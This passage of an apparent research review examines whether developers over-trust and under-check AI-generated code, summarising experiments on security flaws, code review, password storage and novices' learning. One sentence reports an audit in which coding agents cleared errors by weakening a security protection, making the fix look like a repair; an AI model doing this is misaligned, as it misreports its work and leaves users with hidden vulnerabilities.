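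Another participant was less thorough, remarking, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now", which is closer to the popular picture of automation bias. But the AI may also have led people away from useful information without affecting their trust. Most of those who solved the file task securely already knew the proper technique or found it while searching the web, and Perry and colleagues suspect that people with an assistant searched less.

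Codex-davinci-002 is long obsolete. It predates ChatGPT-style assistants and would complete an insecure pattern that a current model avoids, so the percentages in the table don't measure the risk of using a 2026 tool. The overconfidence might persist, since people still have little evidence for judging whether code that runs is secure, but an experiment with a current agent would be needed to confirm this.

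### Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) separated people's beliefs about AI code from the quality of the code. The researchers recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with seven years' experience on average, and asked them to review four short Python files presented as pull requests. Some passages carried a comment attributing them to a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI, with a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced them. People had written all of the code in two open-source projects before October 2021, and the researchers had shortened the files and planted faults in them. Some participants saw each of the seven passages with the label and others saw it without, so any difference in how they read it had to come from the labelling.

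An eye tracker recorded how long the reader's gaze rested on a passage, which indicates how much time they spent processing it, and how far their gaze jumped between resting points. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading.

Participants looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated. The label added about five seconds, or a third, to the 15 seconds they normally spent on a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a more complex passage of 25 lines. It made almost no difference on the simplest passages. The length of the jumps their eyes made did not change, so they scanned the code in the same way. Many still said afterwards that they had reviewed the AI code more thoroughly.

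This is evidence against a simple version of automation bias, in which merely knowing that a machine wrote the code makes professionals pay less attention to it. It does not show that participants caught more flaws, because Khojah and colleagues did not measure whether they found the planted faults. The researchers had also told participants that nobody would assess their performance. The label came with a coloured highlight that set the passage apart from the rest of the file, so the highlight may have drawn part of the extra attention.

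The setting also limits how far the result applies to daily work. Participants had come to review code, sat in front of an eye tracker and had up to ten minutes per file, so the review rate in the formula was close to 100% by design. The experiment shows how people examine a change once they have started, but complacency often means that they never start. Participants were also reading somebody else's code, and might be less patient with a change they had requested themselves and wanted to see finished.

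The interviews suggest that trust affects what reviewers look for. Twenty of the 32 said they had applied the same criteria to all the code, and 12 said they had not. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect sound logic from it and looked for style and consistency problems, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One software test manager trusted AI code more than human code and said they had paid it little attention. Their gaze data, however, showed that they read both kinds of file from top to bottom and spent more time on the labelled passages.

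If such habits carry over to real reviews, trust could lower the detection rate for serious flaws without lowering the review rate or even the time spent. Someone reading for tidy variable names could miss a logic error such as a missing permission check. However, Khojah and colleagues did not find a distinctive gaze pattern for people who changed their criteria, so this remains a possibility based on participants' self-reports.

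Fourteen participants also used the prompt shown in the label. Some read it first, as documentation, while others switched repeatedly between the prompt and the code to check whether the AI had followed it. This is a sensible way to find code that departs from the request, but it won't reveal a rule the request never contained. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, more than half of the vulnerabilities came from such unstated rules.

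Two earlier eye-tracking studies, as Khojah and colleagues describe them, also suggest that programmers redirect their attention. In 2020, Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers who believed a machine had written a patch looked less at the code and more at the tests, with no significant change in how their eyes jumped across the text. Tang and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers who knew they were repairing GitHub Copilot's code searched more and moved more often between code and comments. Turning to the tests is reasonable if the tests are good, but as with Perry's participant and the signature, it doesn't help with flaws that nobody thought to test for.

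### People who distrust the code and use it anyway

If trust were the main reason people don't check generated code, those who distrust AI should check it. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) used screen recordings to compare what participants said with what they did. In its first study, held in a German laboratory between August and November 2023, 21 computer science students had to finish the registration page of a university social network in Java, including the part that saves each new user's password. Some were told to use an AI tool, some to store the password securely, some to do both, and some to do neither. Most of those who used AI used ChatGPT.

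To store passwords safely, a website keeps only a scrambled version of each one, called a hash, which it can compare with what a user types but cannot easily reverse. A random addition called a salt and a deliberately slow hashing method both make stolen hashes harder to crack in bulk. The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7 on such points, with 6 matching the industry standard.

In interviews after the task, 14 of the 21 students said they did not trust an AI's suggestions about security. They mentioned outdated knowledge, data protection and the chance that something was missing. Eleven stressed the importance of checking AI output. In the recordings, only two students checked every snippet before using it. Most of the others pasted at least some code without assessing it, and one assessed none of the code they pasted.

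That last student was among the 14 who distrusted AI on security, but neither of the two who checked everything was. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that distrust alone makes people check, though the group is too small to show that trusting students check more. Distrust led one of the 14 not to use an AI at all.

Students who checked the generated code did not always end up with safer code, either. One of the two who checked consistently never got the registration to work. The other had received a suggestion to use BCrypt, a strong password-hashing method, but did not want to add an outside library and asked ChatGPT for an alternative in plain Java. ChatGPT supplied a fast hash with a salt, which scored 5. A third student, who had never heard of salting, copied a BCrypt example from ChatGPT and scored 6. That student was lucky to get that suggestion, and in a case like this the number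 of flaws in the generated code matters more than anything the person does afterwards.

The highest score, 7, went to a student who said they distrusted AI on security but already knew about hashing and salting. This student read guidance from OWASP and a discussion on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, chose a modern hashing method called Argon2, and only then asked Microsoft Copilot for the code. Besides distrust, the student had relevant knowledge and a second source to compare the answer against. The same may have been true of the successful participants in Perry's file task.

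Surveys need careful interpretation because what people say about generated code can differ from how they check it. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports an industry survey by Snyk, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws, in which 56.4% of software professionals said that AI assistants commonly make insecure suggestions. The responses are self-reported and date from 2024 or earlier, and Snyk has a commercial interest in such worries. The survey result also reflects opinion about AI code in general, and someone who sincerely holds that opinion may still accept a particular function without checking it carefully.

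Yardim and colleagues also surveyed the 80 freelance developers in their second study, whom they hired through Upwork. About half said they distrusted AI suggestions, and most stressed the need to verify them, yet most also thought AI could produce secure suggestions. These answers are also self-reported, and the researchers warn that the freelancers may have wanted to appear careful because a poor impression could lose them later work.

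### Reminders and warnings

The freelancers did the same password task remotely between February and June 2024. They averaged about nine years of software experience, and 46 of the 80 reported using an AI assistant. Yardim and colleagues assigned 20 people to each combination of instructions. The security instruction was one sentence asking participants to make sure the password was stored securely.

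| Instruction | Average score of first submission (0 to 7) | Average score of final submission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store the password securely | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The security sentence significantly raised the scores of first submissions, with or without the instruction to use AI. The researchers then asked the 41 people who had stored passwords unprotected to revise their work, and 35 submitted a new version. In the group without instructions, 15 freelancers got this request, and nine of them then reached the industry standard.

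Those nine could evidently produce a safe solution, with or without an AI's help, and had not done so because nobody had asked them to. Trust in AI cannot be the general explanation, since most of the 15 reported using no AI. The same neglect appeared before AI assistants were common. In an earlier laboratory study that Yardim and colleagues used as a model for theirs, every student who was given no security instruction stored passwords as plain text.

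AI seemed to help people who had security in mind. Among the freelancers given both instructions, the 13 who used an AI averaged 4.6 on their first submission, and the seven who did not averaged 0.9. These groups were not randomly assigned, though. The seven had ignored the instruction to use AI and may have read the rest of the task just as loosely. Four of the 13 AI users still scored only 1 or 2 because they used a fast hash with no salt, or MD5, an old method that is far too easy to crack.

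An AI can also bring up security without any effect. One student in the laboratory, whose instructions mentioned AI but not security, got a reply from ChatGPT that recommended BCrypt among several suggestions for making the page work. The student adopted every suggestion except BCrypt, and later said they had been unaware of security. They had evidently read the reply closely enough to use it, but had no reason to treat the BCrypt recommendation as part of the job. The student added that they would have stored the password securely if they had been working for a company.

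Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, tested how developers respond to bad advice from an AI assistant. They gave 76 freelancers a password task in four conditions, three of which included a ChatGPT-like assistant that they had rigged to suggest MD5. The interventions were prompts about security, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and official guidelines on password storage.

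The interventions made participants more aware of security, and *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites work by Serafini and colleagues as experimental evidence that prompts and warnings reduce the use of insecure AI code. But 32% of the participants notified about the insecure recommendation still accepted a weak solution, mistakenly thinking it was secure and often saying they were confident in it.

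This is stronger evidence of misplaced trust than the ratings in Perry's experiment, because the participants had a specific reason to doubt the code. It also shows that getting people to check the code isn't enough. A developer who doesn't know what makes a password hash safe has to weigh a warning about MD5 against the generated code without knowing which to trust. A better warning would name the safe replacement and, ideally, offer to insert it. In the laboratory study, students had dropped BCrypt for weaker methods after having trouble installing it, so a replacement that works immediately might help more than a more alarming message.

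The security instruction in Yardim's studies worked both as part of the requirements before the task and as a request for revision afterwards. Developers rarely give such an instruction themselves. In the coding sessions observed for *From Preventive to Reactive*, no participant put a security requirement in the first prompt, although they could describe security concerns when asked. The paper recommends that tools ask engineers to confirm the security requirements before generating code in sensitive areas and check the code automatically afterwards, neither of which depends on a person first becoming suspicious.

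### Which of the three claims stands

The best-supported claim is that people trust generated code too much, in the narrow sense that they often believe a particular piece of insecure code is secure. Even developers who say they distrust AI make this mistake, and it also happens with code written without AI. Six of Yardim's freelancers declined to revise code that left passwords unprotected, most of them because they thought a simple encoding or the database itself protected the passwords, and four of those six had used no AI. An assistant may make such mistakes more common by supplying code that looks finished, but only Perry's experiment compared the confidence of people with and without one, and it used a model that is now obsolete.

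It is still unproven that trust in generated code makes people check it less. Khojah's reviewers spent more time on supposedly AI-generated code, and the students who distrusted AI mostly pasted its code anyway. Neither result shows what happens over months of work with an agent that is nearly always right, where research on complacency suggests the most trouble would occur. Some of Khojah's participants said that they review changes from familiar or senior colleagues less thoroughly. Developers could come to treat an agent with a long record of working code the same way, and an hour-long experiment would not reveal this.

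Less checking must let more flaws through if the checker has any chance of finding them, but none of these experiments measured how many more. A second look greatly helped the nine people who fixed their password storage as soon as somebody asked, but it would not have helped the freelancers who accepted MD5 after a warning, because their detection rate for that flaw was zero.

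## How skill affects checking and the finding of vulnerabilities

The freelancers who accepted MD5 lacked knowledge that should raise the detection rate, d. Skill may also raise the review rate, r, since reading code is more worthwhile for people who can follow it. Researchers have mostly studied the two rates separately, using surveys to ask people how often they check generated code and experiments to count the flaws in code that people write or review.

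### Who says they check

In February 2026, Fawzy and colleagues asked 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals the same questions. All of them practised vibe coding. About three quarters used ChatGPT, so their answers probably describe chat assistants more than agents.

The three groups had similar opinions of the code they got. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the median answer in every group was between 3 and 4 for statements such as "Vibe-coded code is often fragile or error-prone". But people can agree with such statements without being able to find faults in the code, and none of the statements was about security.

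The three groups differed more in how often they said they check AI-generated code. About 45% of the professionals said they always check it before using it, and a similar share of the novices said they often do. The non-developers' answers varied more, with more at the low end, and they were the only group in which anyone said they never check.

Answers to two other questions on the same subject did not differ significantly between the three groups. All three tended to deny running AI code without checking it first, and to agree that they test or review it carefully. "Checking" may also have meant different things to different people. Running the code once to see if it works was equally common in all groups, and someone who can't read code could reasonably call that a check. A single run would not have exposed the flaw on the club's profile page.

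The difference could also come partly from what people were making. Of the professionals, 68.5% used vibe coding for paid work, compared with 27.8% of the non-developers, who more often used it for hobbies and creative projects. The same person may read code less closely for a hobby project than for an employer.

When something went wrong, non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI for another attempt instead of debugging by hand. They were also more likely than either of the other groups to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code. These differences matter mainly for errors that show up when the program runs, which a missing permission check does not.

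### Hours of practice or type of person

Fawzy and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how each of several factors related to how often people said they checked, holding the other factors constant. The results are odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means higher odds of checking more often, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
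| Novice, compared with non-developer | 1.25 | 0.81 to 1.93 |
| Professional, compared with non-developer | 1.40 | 0.83 to 2.34 |
| Weekly hours of vibe coding | 1.02 | 0.84 to 1.25 |
| Time since starting vibe coding | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |
| Weekly hours of other coding | 1.15 | 1.01 to 1.31 |

Only coding without AI was a significant predictor. Each step up the questionnaire's scale of hours was associated with 1.15 times the odds of checking more often, so five steps would roughly double the odds.

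The regression suggests which part of experience goes with checking, but it doesn't show that experience is irrelevant or that being a professional makes no difference. The model holds hours of coding without AI constant, so its figure for professionals compares them with non-developers who write just as much code by hand. Those hours are a large part of what makes someone a professional. About half of the professionals coded without AI for at least 11 hours a week, while nearly half of the non-developers did none. Fawzy and colleagues themselves describe the usage measures as dimensions of experience.

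Even that reading is tentative, because the interval for hours only just excludes 1 and the interval for professionals is wide enough to allow for a large difference. The direction of causation is also unknown. Writing code by hand might teach people what to look for, but careful people who distrust generated code might also choose to write more of their own.

All of these answers are self-reported, and Fawzy and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated how careful they are. The concern is serious because few of Yardim's students who stressed the importance of checking did it consistently. Professionals may also feel more pressure than hobbyists to say that they always check.

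### How secure the finished code is

Looking at finished code avoids this problem. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 159 developers through Upwork, with an average of six and a half years' experience. They asked the developers to complete a small Python web application in which users register, log in and manage a list of links. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Gemini, Google's chat assistant, and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security.

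Two researchers read each program and gave it a point for each of five flaws it avoided, then cross-checked their findings with two static analysis tools. Among the 138 programs that worked, the average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.077). On average, even the best group avoided fewer than half of the flaws, yet all three groups rated the security of their own work above 5 out of 7.

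The comparison excluded programs that didn't work, which may have affected the results. Twelve of the 53 people with free Gemini failed to produce a working program, compared with six of those without AI and three of those with paid Gemini. If the people who failed were weaker programmers, the free group's average overstates how well that group did.

The totals also hide a large difference between types of flaw.

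| Flaw | What an attacker can do | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | Read stolen passwords or crack them quickly | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | Enter text that the database carries out as a command | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | Enter a script that runs in other visitors' browsers | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) | Make a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended | 96% | 93% | 96% |
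| Improper input validation | Submit data that the program should have refused | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Each percentage is the share of working programs that had that flaw. Password storage and SQL injection account for about nine tenths of the difference between people with and without Gemini. The rates for CSRF and input validation hardly differed between the two groups.

A likely reason is that the first two flaws have standard fixes of a line or two, made where the program handles a password or a database command. Protection against CSRF has to cover every form on the site, and input validation requires someone to decide what counts as valid. The benchmark by Wu and colleagues showed a similar divide among agents.

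The participants also knew more about some flaws than others. Nineteen said they had taken steps against SQL injection, four mentioned CSRF and two mentioned cross-site scripting. Almost every program was vulnerable to CSRF, but nobody described it as difficult, probably because most participants had never thought about it.

Two participants' comments show how knowledge can help or mislead someone checking an assistant's work. One participant noticed that Gemini's first version of the registration code stored passwords as plain text, and credited their background knowledge of password storage. Another was sure that Gemini had used the wrong symbol in a database command, changed it, and then discovered that Gemini had been right.

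### Years of programming and security experience

More experienced programmers wrote somewhat safer code, but Jost and colleagues give two figures for the size of the effect. In the text, they report that one standard deviation more programming experience, about five years, multiplies the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.43. Their regression table gives 1.23. The table is the better source because it shows the complete model, and they later describe the increase as 23% in the text.

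Participants avoided 41% of the flaws on average. With an odds ratio of 1.23, five more years of experience would raise that to about 46%, an increase from just over 2 points to 2.3. An engineer with ten extra years would still be expected to leave about half of these flaws in the program.

Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace programming experience, but their experiment hardly tests this. In the same model, the odds ratio for paid Gemini compared with no AI is 1.54, larger than the ratio for five years of experience, though it falls just short of significance after correction for comparing three groups. The model also assumes that experience has the same effect with and without AI. To test whether an assistant makes up for inexperience, the researchers would have had to check whether the gap between experienced and inexperienced programmers narrows when both have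 one.

Security experience did not help. People who reported having some scored 1.95 on average, and those who reported none scored 2.20. The result again differs within the paper. The odds ratio is 0.75 in the text, where it is described as nearly significant, but 0.77 in the table, with a p-value of 0.151. Without AI, the two groups' averages were almost identical. The gap came mainly from users of paid Gemini, among whom the 19 people without security experience averaged 2.68 and the 31 with it averaged 2.00.

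Jost and colleagues suggest that people with security experience may have been overconfident. People without it may also have accepted more of Gemini's code, which for password storage was often better than what participants wrote themselves. One participant trusted the code because they didn't know enough to tell whether it was insecure. The groups were small, so the gap could also be due to chance.

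The measure of security experience was crude. Anyone who had taken a course, worked on security in their spare time or implemented a security measure at work counted as experienced, and only three of the 159 had a degree in the subject. A result based on this measure can't rule out that people who understand CSRF are better at preventing it.

### Two experiments with older assistants

Earlier experiments also found that assistants did little harm to the security of people's code. In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C over two weeks, some of them with an early OpenAI code model. The programs written with the model had slightly more security bugs but were more often correct.

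In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) gave 25 people two programming problems in C. Each person solved one with GitHub Copilot, which was still an autocomplete tool at the time, and one without it. Each program's score was the percentage of possible flaws it avoided. On the easier problem, a sign-in function, the median score was 81.8% both with and without Copilot. On the harder one, processing a file of transactions, it was 54.2% with Copilot and 41.7% without.

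Neither result was statistically significant, but Asare and colleagues think Copilot may help more with difficult problems. They suggest that people struggling to get a program to work stop thinking about security, while the quality of Copilot's suggestions stays the same. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Of the 17 people who produced two working programs, eight did better with Copilot and nine without it.

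These results look more favourable than those of Perry and colleagues, whose participants mostly did worse with AI. This may be because Perry's participants were asked directly for security operations such as encryption, where a bad suggestion spoils the whole answer. The two C experiments included ordinary programming tasks in which security risks were incidental.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about skill, however. Sandoval's participants were all students, and so were 23 of Asare's 25. Asare and colleagues deliberately did not select people by security experience, and they recommend a separate study of its effect. The experiments also measured the security of programs that people wrote with some help, whereas someone who supervises a coding agent has to notice what is wrong with existing code that appears to work.

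### The missing check on a profile page

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Faisal Haque Bappy and colleagues watched 14 professional engineers program with Gemini CLI, a terminal-based coding agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro. They recruited the engineers between November 2025 and January 2026. Each participant chose to add a feature, start a new project or fix a bug. The task descriptions did not mention security, but each participant had just been interviewed about it.

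None of the 14 asked for security in their first prompt (elsewhere, the paper says 12 did not), but two noticed a security problem that the task had not mentioned.

One of the two was adding a feature that lets users update their profile. The task description said that each request would contain a user number, a display name and a short biography. The agent's code had the same flaw as the club's website. It took the user number from the request instead of from the session, the server's own record of who is logged in. The engineer saw the problem immediately and pointed out that "any user can update the profile".

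The task description put the user number in the request, and the agent did what the description implied. A reviewer who compared the code with the description would have found that they matched. This engineer instead compared the code with their own idea of how such a feature should work, and said afterwards that people have to cross-check the code themselves because they know how it should be implemented.

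Five other participants also worked on this feature, and none of them caught an unstated security problem. One was the engineer with the longest experience in the study, who had described treating the AI like a slightly junior colleague and reading its code before running it. Bappy and colleagues do not report whether the agent made the same mistake in each session, so these results don't give a detection rate of one in six.

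After fixing a fault that put uploaded files in the wrong users' folders, the second engineer asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. It raised the risk of denial-of-service attacks, in which someone overwhelms a server with traffic. The engineer admitted that they had not thought of this. They found the risk through their habit of asking.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that experience did not reliably predict who would catch a flaw. The engineer who found the profile flaw had about two years of experience, and the one who questioned the agent had three. But nobody in the study had more than five, so it provides little evidence about whether an engineer with fifteen years of web development experience would have noticed the missing check.

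The comparison is weak even within that range. Only two people succeeded, so a strong effect of experience could easily have gone undetected. Bappy and colleagues also divided participants by when they had entered the profession, but the "pre-AI" group, which was supposed to contain people who started before 2022, included two with only two years of experience.

In the interviews, participants with more years of experience named types of vulnerability more precisely, but they did not carry this precision over into their prompts. One engineer who was satisfied with the agent's output said they would not have accepted it in their real job, so the study setting may have contributed.

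### What reviewers miss in code written by people

Reviewers also miss many flaws in code written without AI. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java from a system for managing employees' holidays. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The instructions did not mention security.

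Each reviewer received one of two versions of the code, chosen at random. One was open to SQL injection. The other accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative number. After the review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Planted flaw | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
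|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

The paper's text gives 18% for the unchecked quantity, but 14 out of 66 is 21%. SQL injection and the unchecked quantity both arise because the program trusts what a user enters, and both are simple to fix. But SQL injection has a recognisable pattern that appears in every textbook on the subject, and some reviewers said they think of it whenever they see a database command. To find the unchecked quantity, reviewers had to imagine a user entering a number that no honest user would. Finding the profile flaw takes the same kind of imagination.

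The warning helped 20 of the 80 people who had missed their flaw to find it. Evidently, these people could recognise it but had been looking for something else, such as good programming style. The other 60 still couldn't find it. Some said they lacked the knowledge, and eight reported an ordinary bug as the vulnerability.

The researchers had planted that bug to see whether people were taking the review seriously, and 76 of the 146 found it. Finding the bug was not significantly associated with finding the vulnerability, so someone who is good at spotting ordinary errors may still be a poor judge of whether code is secure.

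Braz and colleagues also tested which kinds of experience were associated with finding the vulnerability in the first review. Years of professional development had no significant effect. Participants who often reviewed code were significantly more likely to find the vulnerability, as were those who regularly thought about vulnerabilities while writing code. Security courses and up-to-date knowledge were also linked with success, but only for SQL injection, and these links were no longer significant in the model that included all the factors.

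A later experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested the effect of asking for a security review from the start. The 150 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed code with two flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated method of encryption or hashing. Some participants received only a general request to review the code, while others were also told that the researchers were interested in security.

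According to the paper, that instruction made people eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. In the 2021 paper, people were "seven times more likely" to find SQL injection than the unchecked quantity, but that is a ratio of odds. The shares who found each flaw, 65% and 21%, differ by a factor of about three. If the later paper calculates its figure the same way, the eightfold increase also overstates the change in the share of flaws found. The effect is still large for a sentence or two of instructions.

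Two other groups received a checklist as well as the instruction, either a general one or a short one tailored to the change and its flaws. Neither group did significantly better than people given the instruction alone. This is surprising, since a tailored checklist almost shows people where to look. Perhaps the instruction had already prompted everyone who had the relevant knowledge, while the others couldn't use the list because they didn't recognise its items in code.

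Reviewers who know they are looking for vulnerabilities still overlook some. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and no developer found all seven.

People wrote the code in these three studies, so the results may not apply exactly to generated code. The results are still a reasonable first guess, because reviewers in Khojah's eye-tracking experiment scanned supposedly AI-generated code much as they scanned other code. They also make it harder to blame AI for everything a reviewer misses, since a company that relied on its engineers to find missing permission checks by reading code was taking a risk before any of them used an assistant.

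### Which skills make a difference

Different measures of skill gave quite different results, which becomes clearer with the studies side by side.

| Measure of skill | Study | Outcome | Link with better results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of programming | Jost and colleagues | Flaws avoided when writing code | Small but significant |
| Years of professional development | Braz and colleagues, 2021 | Vulnerability found in review | Not significant |
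| Time of entering the profession | Bappy and colleagues | Unstated flaw noticed | None visible, with two successes |
| Any security experience | Jost and colleagues | Flaws avoided when writing code | Not significant |
| Frequency of code review | Braz and colleagues, 2021 | Vulnerability found in review | Significant |
| Thinking about vulnerabilities while coding | Braz and colleagues, 2021 | Vulnerability found in review | Significant |
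| Hours of coding without AI | Fawzy and colleagues | Self-reported checking | Significant, but only just |

Years of experience are a poor guide, especially to whether someone will find a flaw in finished code. Jost's small positive result concerns code that people wrote, with or without help. Experienced programmers may write safer code partly out of habit, for example by always handling database commands in the same safe way. That habit does not necessarily help them notice when somebody else's program handles those commands unsafely.

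The more promising measures describe what people currently do. Someone who reviewed code every day for ten years and then became a manager still has ten years of experience but is out of practice. The same could happen to an engineer who hands all the coding to agents, but these studies can't show whether it does because they compared different people at one point in time. People who already cared about security may simply have been more willing to review code.

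Knowledge of particular flaws probably matters most, though few of these studies measured it directly. The detection rate in the formula is therefore better treated as a separate number for each type of flaw. Braz's reviewers had a rate of 65% for SQL injection and 21% for an unchecked quantity, though the two groups did not differ in experience. Jost's participants had a rate close to zero for CSRF, with or without an assistant. A company deciding whether an engineer can safely approve an agent's work on a login page would learn more by showing them a few faulty login pages than by reading their CV.

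Reviewers also have to remember what they know at the right moment. In Braz's study, a quarter of the reviewers who missed a flaw found it once they knew there was one. A reminder to look for security problems takes little effort and works well for such reviewers. It helps much less with a novice who has never heard of CSRF or a non-developer who cannot read the code. Fawzy and colleagues cite earlier research in which people without formal training often failed to detect errors in AI-generated code even after an explicit warning.

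Asking the agent what could still be wrong, as one engineer in Bappy's study did, requires less knowledge. It could also help non-developers, since the agents that Sun and colleagues tested could identify most of their own flaws when asked. The user still has to remember to ask, and must then judge whether the answer describes a real problem and whether the agent has fixed it.

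## How novices come to accept code they cannot judge

Judging an agent's answer, or the code itself, takes knowledge that people used to gain by writing code. Someone who programs a profile page by hand has to decide how the server identifies whose record to change. They get it wrong, then work out why the page fails. After a few such pages they have a mental model, an idea of what each part of a program does and what would happen without it. A novice who asks an AI for the page skips that practice and goes straight to reviewing, which is hard without a mental model.

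### Request, run, repair

Suppose a novice is making a club's profile page. The AI returns sixty lines of code that run, but the novice could not have written them and has no expectation to compare them with. When a changed phone number disappears after the page reloads, the novice describes the problem or pastes in an error message. The AI alters a few lines, the number now stays after a reload, and the novice moves on to the next feature.

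This loop works quite well for flaws that stop the program or visibly spoil the result, because each one prompts another request. The missing check on whose record the server overwrites has no visible symptom, so it remains after every round. A round can also add a flaw. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, agents sometimes cleared an error by weakening a protection, which looks like a repair on the screen. The loop ends when the errors stop, and the novice then has little reason to look further.

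### Finishing without understanding

In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students in a first programming course at a small American university work on a C++ program with GitHub Copilot in the editor and ChatGPT in a browser tab. The students had up to 35 minutes to write a program that reads numbers until the user enters zero, then reports whether more of them were positive or negative. They thought aloud while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

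One student said they used ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver" and asked it for instructions without the full answer. ChatGPT gave both. The student read the first instruction, then scrolled down and copied the code. The code used a loop they didn't understand, and they asked the researcher how a loop stops. Their own changes produced several error messages, so they undid them and pasted the program back into ChatGPT. After two more rounds, it passed every test. When another student got stuck, ChatGPT explained four problems with their code. The eye tracker showed that they skipped the explanation and looked straight at the corrected program, which they imitated until their own version passed.

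Twenty of the 21 students using AI finished the task. Ten of the 21 had struggled, but nine of those ten still ended up with a working program. In an earlier study with the same task but no AI, 11 of 31 students ran out of time, and all 11 knew they had failed. The two groups came from different courses. Prather and colleagues judged that most of the students who struggled in the AI group overestimated how much they had understood. They based this "illusion of competence" on what the students said and did, as nobody tested the students' understanding afterwards.

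The other 11 students used the same tools without such trouble. They generally knew what they wanted to write, took suggestions that matched it and ignored the rest, and one finished in five minutes. The paper reports that students with difficulties accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions on average and the others 24.5%. Averages calculated from the individual students' figures are 32.5% and 25.1%, apparently because the published averages count one struggling student in the wrong group. Either way the gap is modest, and three of the fast students accepted about 30%, so recognising bad suggestions probably matters more than accepting few.

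All of this concerns correctness. The course's automatic checker ran each submission through a set of test cases, so a student could keep trying until the program was right. A novice building something of their own has no such checker, and even if they had one, it would not test for security flaws.

### What people learn when an AI helps

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested understanding in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised experiment published by Anthropic. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least once a week but were new to Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic's summary calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

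Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs as fast as they could. Half of them had a chat assistant, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code, and debugging.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). That is 15 percentage points, although the paper reports 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group was about two minutes faster, but this difference could be due to chance. Everyone in the AI group finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI did not finish the second.

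The gap was largest for debugging and smallest for reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but their explanation is convincing. People without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own, which gave them practice in debugging. Novices who ask the AI to fix each error miss this practice. Debugging is also the tested skill closest to supervising an AI, since it involves seeing that code is wrong and why.

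Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then left the writing to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
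| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The people who most often went back to the assistant for repairs learned the least and took the longest. This complicates the advice to ask an agent what is wrong with its code. Doing so may well catch a flaw but leave the person no better at spotting the next one. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI, so their approach preserved learning but did not improve it. The 86% figure comes from two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested in the library.

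Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it has a commercial interest in the results of such studies. This result is more believable because it reflects badly on coding assistants in general, although the one tested ran on a competitor's model. Anthropic's summary also mentions the learning modes in its own products, which the experiment did not test. The researchers preregistered their plan and published their annotated transcripts of the sessions.

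The quiz did not cover security, and it came straight after the task, so nobody knows whether the difference lasts. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, since some participants seemed to think the problem through while writing a question. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) provides some evidence on agents. Participants built websites either with an agent writing the code or mostly by themselves, then answered questions about their code and extended it. Using agents improved productivity but harmed understanding.

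### Can beginners find the errors?

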